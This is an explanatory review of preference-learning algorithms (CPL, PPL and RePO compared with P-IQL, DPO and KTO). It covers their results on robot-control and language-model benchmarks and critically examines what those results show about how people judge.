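### How well CPL worked

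Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six simulated robot-arm tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark. For each task, they recorded 2,500 episodes from policies that succeeded about half the time and cut them into clips of 64 steps. A program then labelled pairs of clips using regret estimates from a nearly perfect agent.

CPL's main rival, P-IQL, learned a reward function by assuming that preferences depend on partial return, then trained a policy on that reward. When the algorithms received the robot's state as numbers and only one comparison for every two clips, CPL beat the earlier methods on five of the six tasks. With camera images and many comparisons per clip, it beat P-IQL on four tasks and tied on one. With images and few comparisons, the two were about equal on most tasks. CPL trained in 10.2 hours and had 2.1 million parameters, compared with 16.5 hours and 9.6 million parameters for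 P-IQL.

Because the labels followed regret, P-IQL learned an approximation of A* and used it as a reward. Hejna and colleagues prove that using the exact A* as the reward wouldn't change the best policy, and they even expected regret labels to help P-IQL. The comparison therefore tests Knox and colleagues' claim about the detour through reinforcement learning. CPL did as well or better in most cases, with less computation. The comparison doesn't show how people judge, because none of the labels came from people.

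A second experiment used human labels for walking and hopping robots, which Kim, Park and colleagues had collected for *Preference Transformer*, with 100 or 500 labels per dataset. As before, a score of 100 is expert performance.

| Recordings | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, including expert behaviour | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, from an agent in training | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
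| Hopper, including expert behaviour | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, from an agent in training | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |
| Average | 80.1 | 88.1 | 84.8 |

CPL beat P-IQL on three of the four datasets but did much worse on the fourth. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the labels in that dataset don't follow regret, because one person produced them using rules fixed in advance. This is plausible, but they suggested it after seeing the result. They also changed CPL for this test by training a network to predict the human choices and using its predictions as extra labels, so the scores depend partly on that network.

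### Taking account of who produced the clip

CPL evaluates each action as if optimal behaviour would follow it. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho, Ju and colleagues, 2025) argues that this causes errors when clips come from agents of different quality. Suppose a skilled agent does best by going to one state, where it can earn 20, while a clumsy agent does best by going to another, where it can earn 10. Labellers who take skill into account will prefer the first state for the skilled agent and the second for the clumsy one. An algorithm that treats every clip as coming from an optimal agent will attribute this difference to chance in the environment and learn incorrectly from the labels.

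Their method, PPL, therefore records which policy produced each clip and changes the score of an action to

score = α × [log π*(a|s) − expected future difference between the clip's policy and π*]

The first term is CPL's score. The second measures how far the agent in the clip is likely to stray from optimal behaviour afterwards. Cho and colleagues use "regret" only for the two terms combined, and call CPL's score the optimal advantage. Like SP3O, PPL assumes that people judge a clip by what this particular agent will do next.

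Cho and colleagues tested PPL on MetaWorld with both uniform and mixed sets of recordings, and report significant improvements in learning from recorded data. This suggests that telling the algorithm where a clip came from helps. To show that human labellers also take a clip's source into account, an experimenter would have to tell people which agent they were watching and see whether their choices changed.

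### Regret in language models

In 2026, some of the same researchers adapted PPL to language models in a method called RePO (Kim et al.). RePO replaces log π* with the logarithm of the ratio between the new model's probability and a reference model's, as in DPO, and keeps the term for future behaviour. When the probabilities of the model that wrote an answer were not recorded, a variant called RePO_det treats the answer as the only one that model could have given.

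For general questions, four language models each answered 16,000 prompts, and GPT-5-mini scored the answers. Each training pair consisted of the best answer and another chosen at random. For mathematics, each pair consisted of a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem.

The table compares RePO with DPO and with KTO, which learns from single answers labelled "good" or "bad". The first three rows show how often another language model preferred the trained model's answers to those of a fixed opponent. The rest show the percentage of maths problems the trained model solved, averaged over five runs. The number in each row is the size of the trained model in billions of parameters.

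| Test | DPO | KTO | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length (1.7) | 23.9 | 34.7 | 36.6 |
| Arena-Hard (1.7) | 23.4 | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Arena-Hard (4) | 44.5 | 63.9 | 60.1 |
| GSM8K (1.7) | 76.1 | 79.4 | 79.3 |
| MATH (1.7) | 48.9 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Minerva (1.7) | 15.1 | 16.4 | 20.5 |
| GSM8K (4) | 87.7 | 91.7 | 89.4 |
| MATH (4) | 56.3 | 66.7 | 63.8 |
| Minerva (4) | 24.6 | 26.8 | 21.7 |

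RePO usually beats DPO, but KTO is at least as strong as RePO. KTO had the best average on three of the five maths benchmarks with the smaller model and on four with the larger one. The maths comparison also gives RePO an advantage, because Kim and colleagues tuned only their own two methods and settled on a learning rate ten times that of the others. They tuned every method in the experiments on general questions, so tuning is a less likely explanation for RePO's lead over DPO there.

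Kim and colleagues also tested whether RePO favours complete solutions without being trained to, as they think people typically do. They cut the last 16 to 80 tokens off correct solutions and used both methods to train models to prefer the complete versions. On GSM8K, the smaller model's score rose from 72.6% to 77.7% with DPO and stayed at about 80% with RePO. They conclude that RePO already included the preference that this training added to DPO. However, DPO scored 77.3% on GSM8K in their main comparison without the extra data, and they don't explain why that differs from the 72.6% here.

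### What the gains are evidence for

The case for these methods rests on both a claim about how people judge and a claim about computation. For example, *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, a 2025 paper on learning safe behaviour from recorded data, gives two reasons for using CPL: critics doubt that people judge by summed reward, and reinforcement learning on a learned reward is computationally difficult. A method that avoids that difficulty can do better even if the critics are wrong about how people judge.

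RePO's results don't show whether partial return or the original regret model better describes human preferences, because its training pairs consist of complete answers to the same prompt, for which the two models agree. Its lead over DPO must therefore come from something other than the difference between them, such as the term for the model that wrote the answer or the way RePO spreads credit over tokens. The labels also come from a program rather than people. The program checks the final answer to a maths problem, and doesn't predict how a solution will continue or compare it with a better one.

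CPL's experiment with human labels is more relevant, but it changed the preference model and the learning algorithm at the same time. A fairer test would use the same learning algorithm for both preference models and compare how well they predict human answers not used in training, with clips that start and end in different situations.
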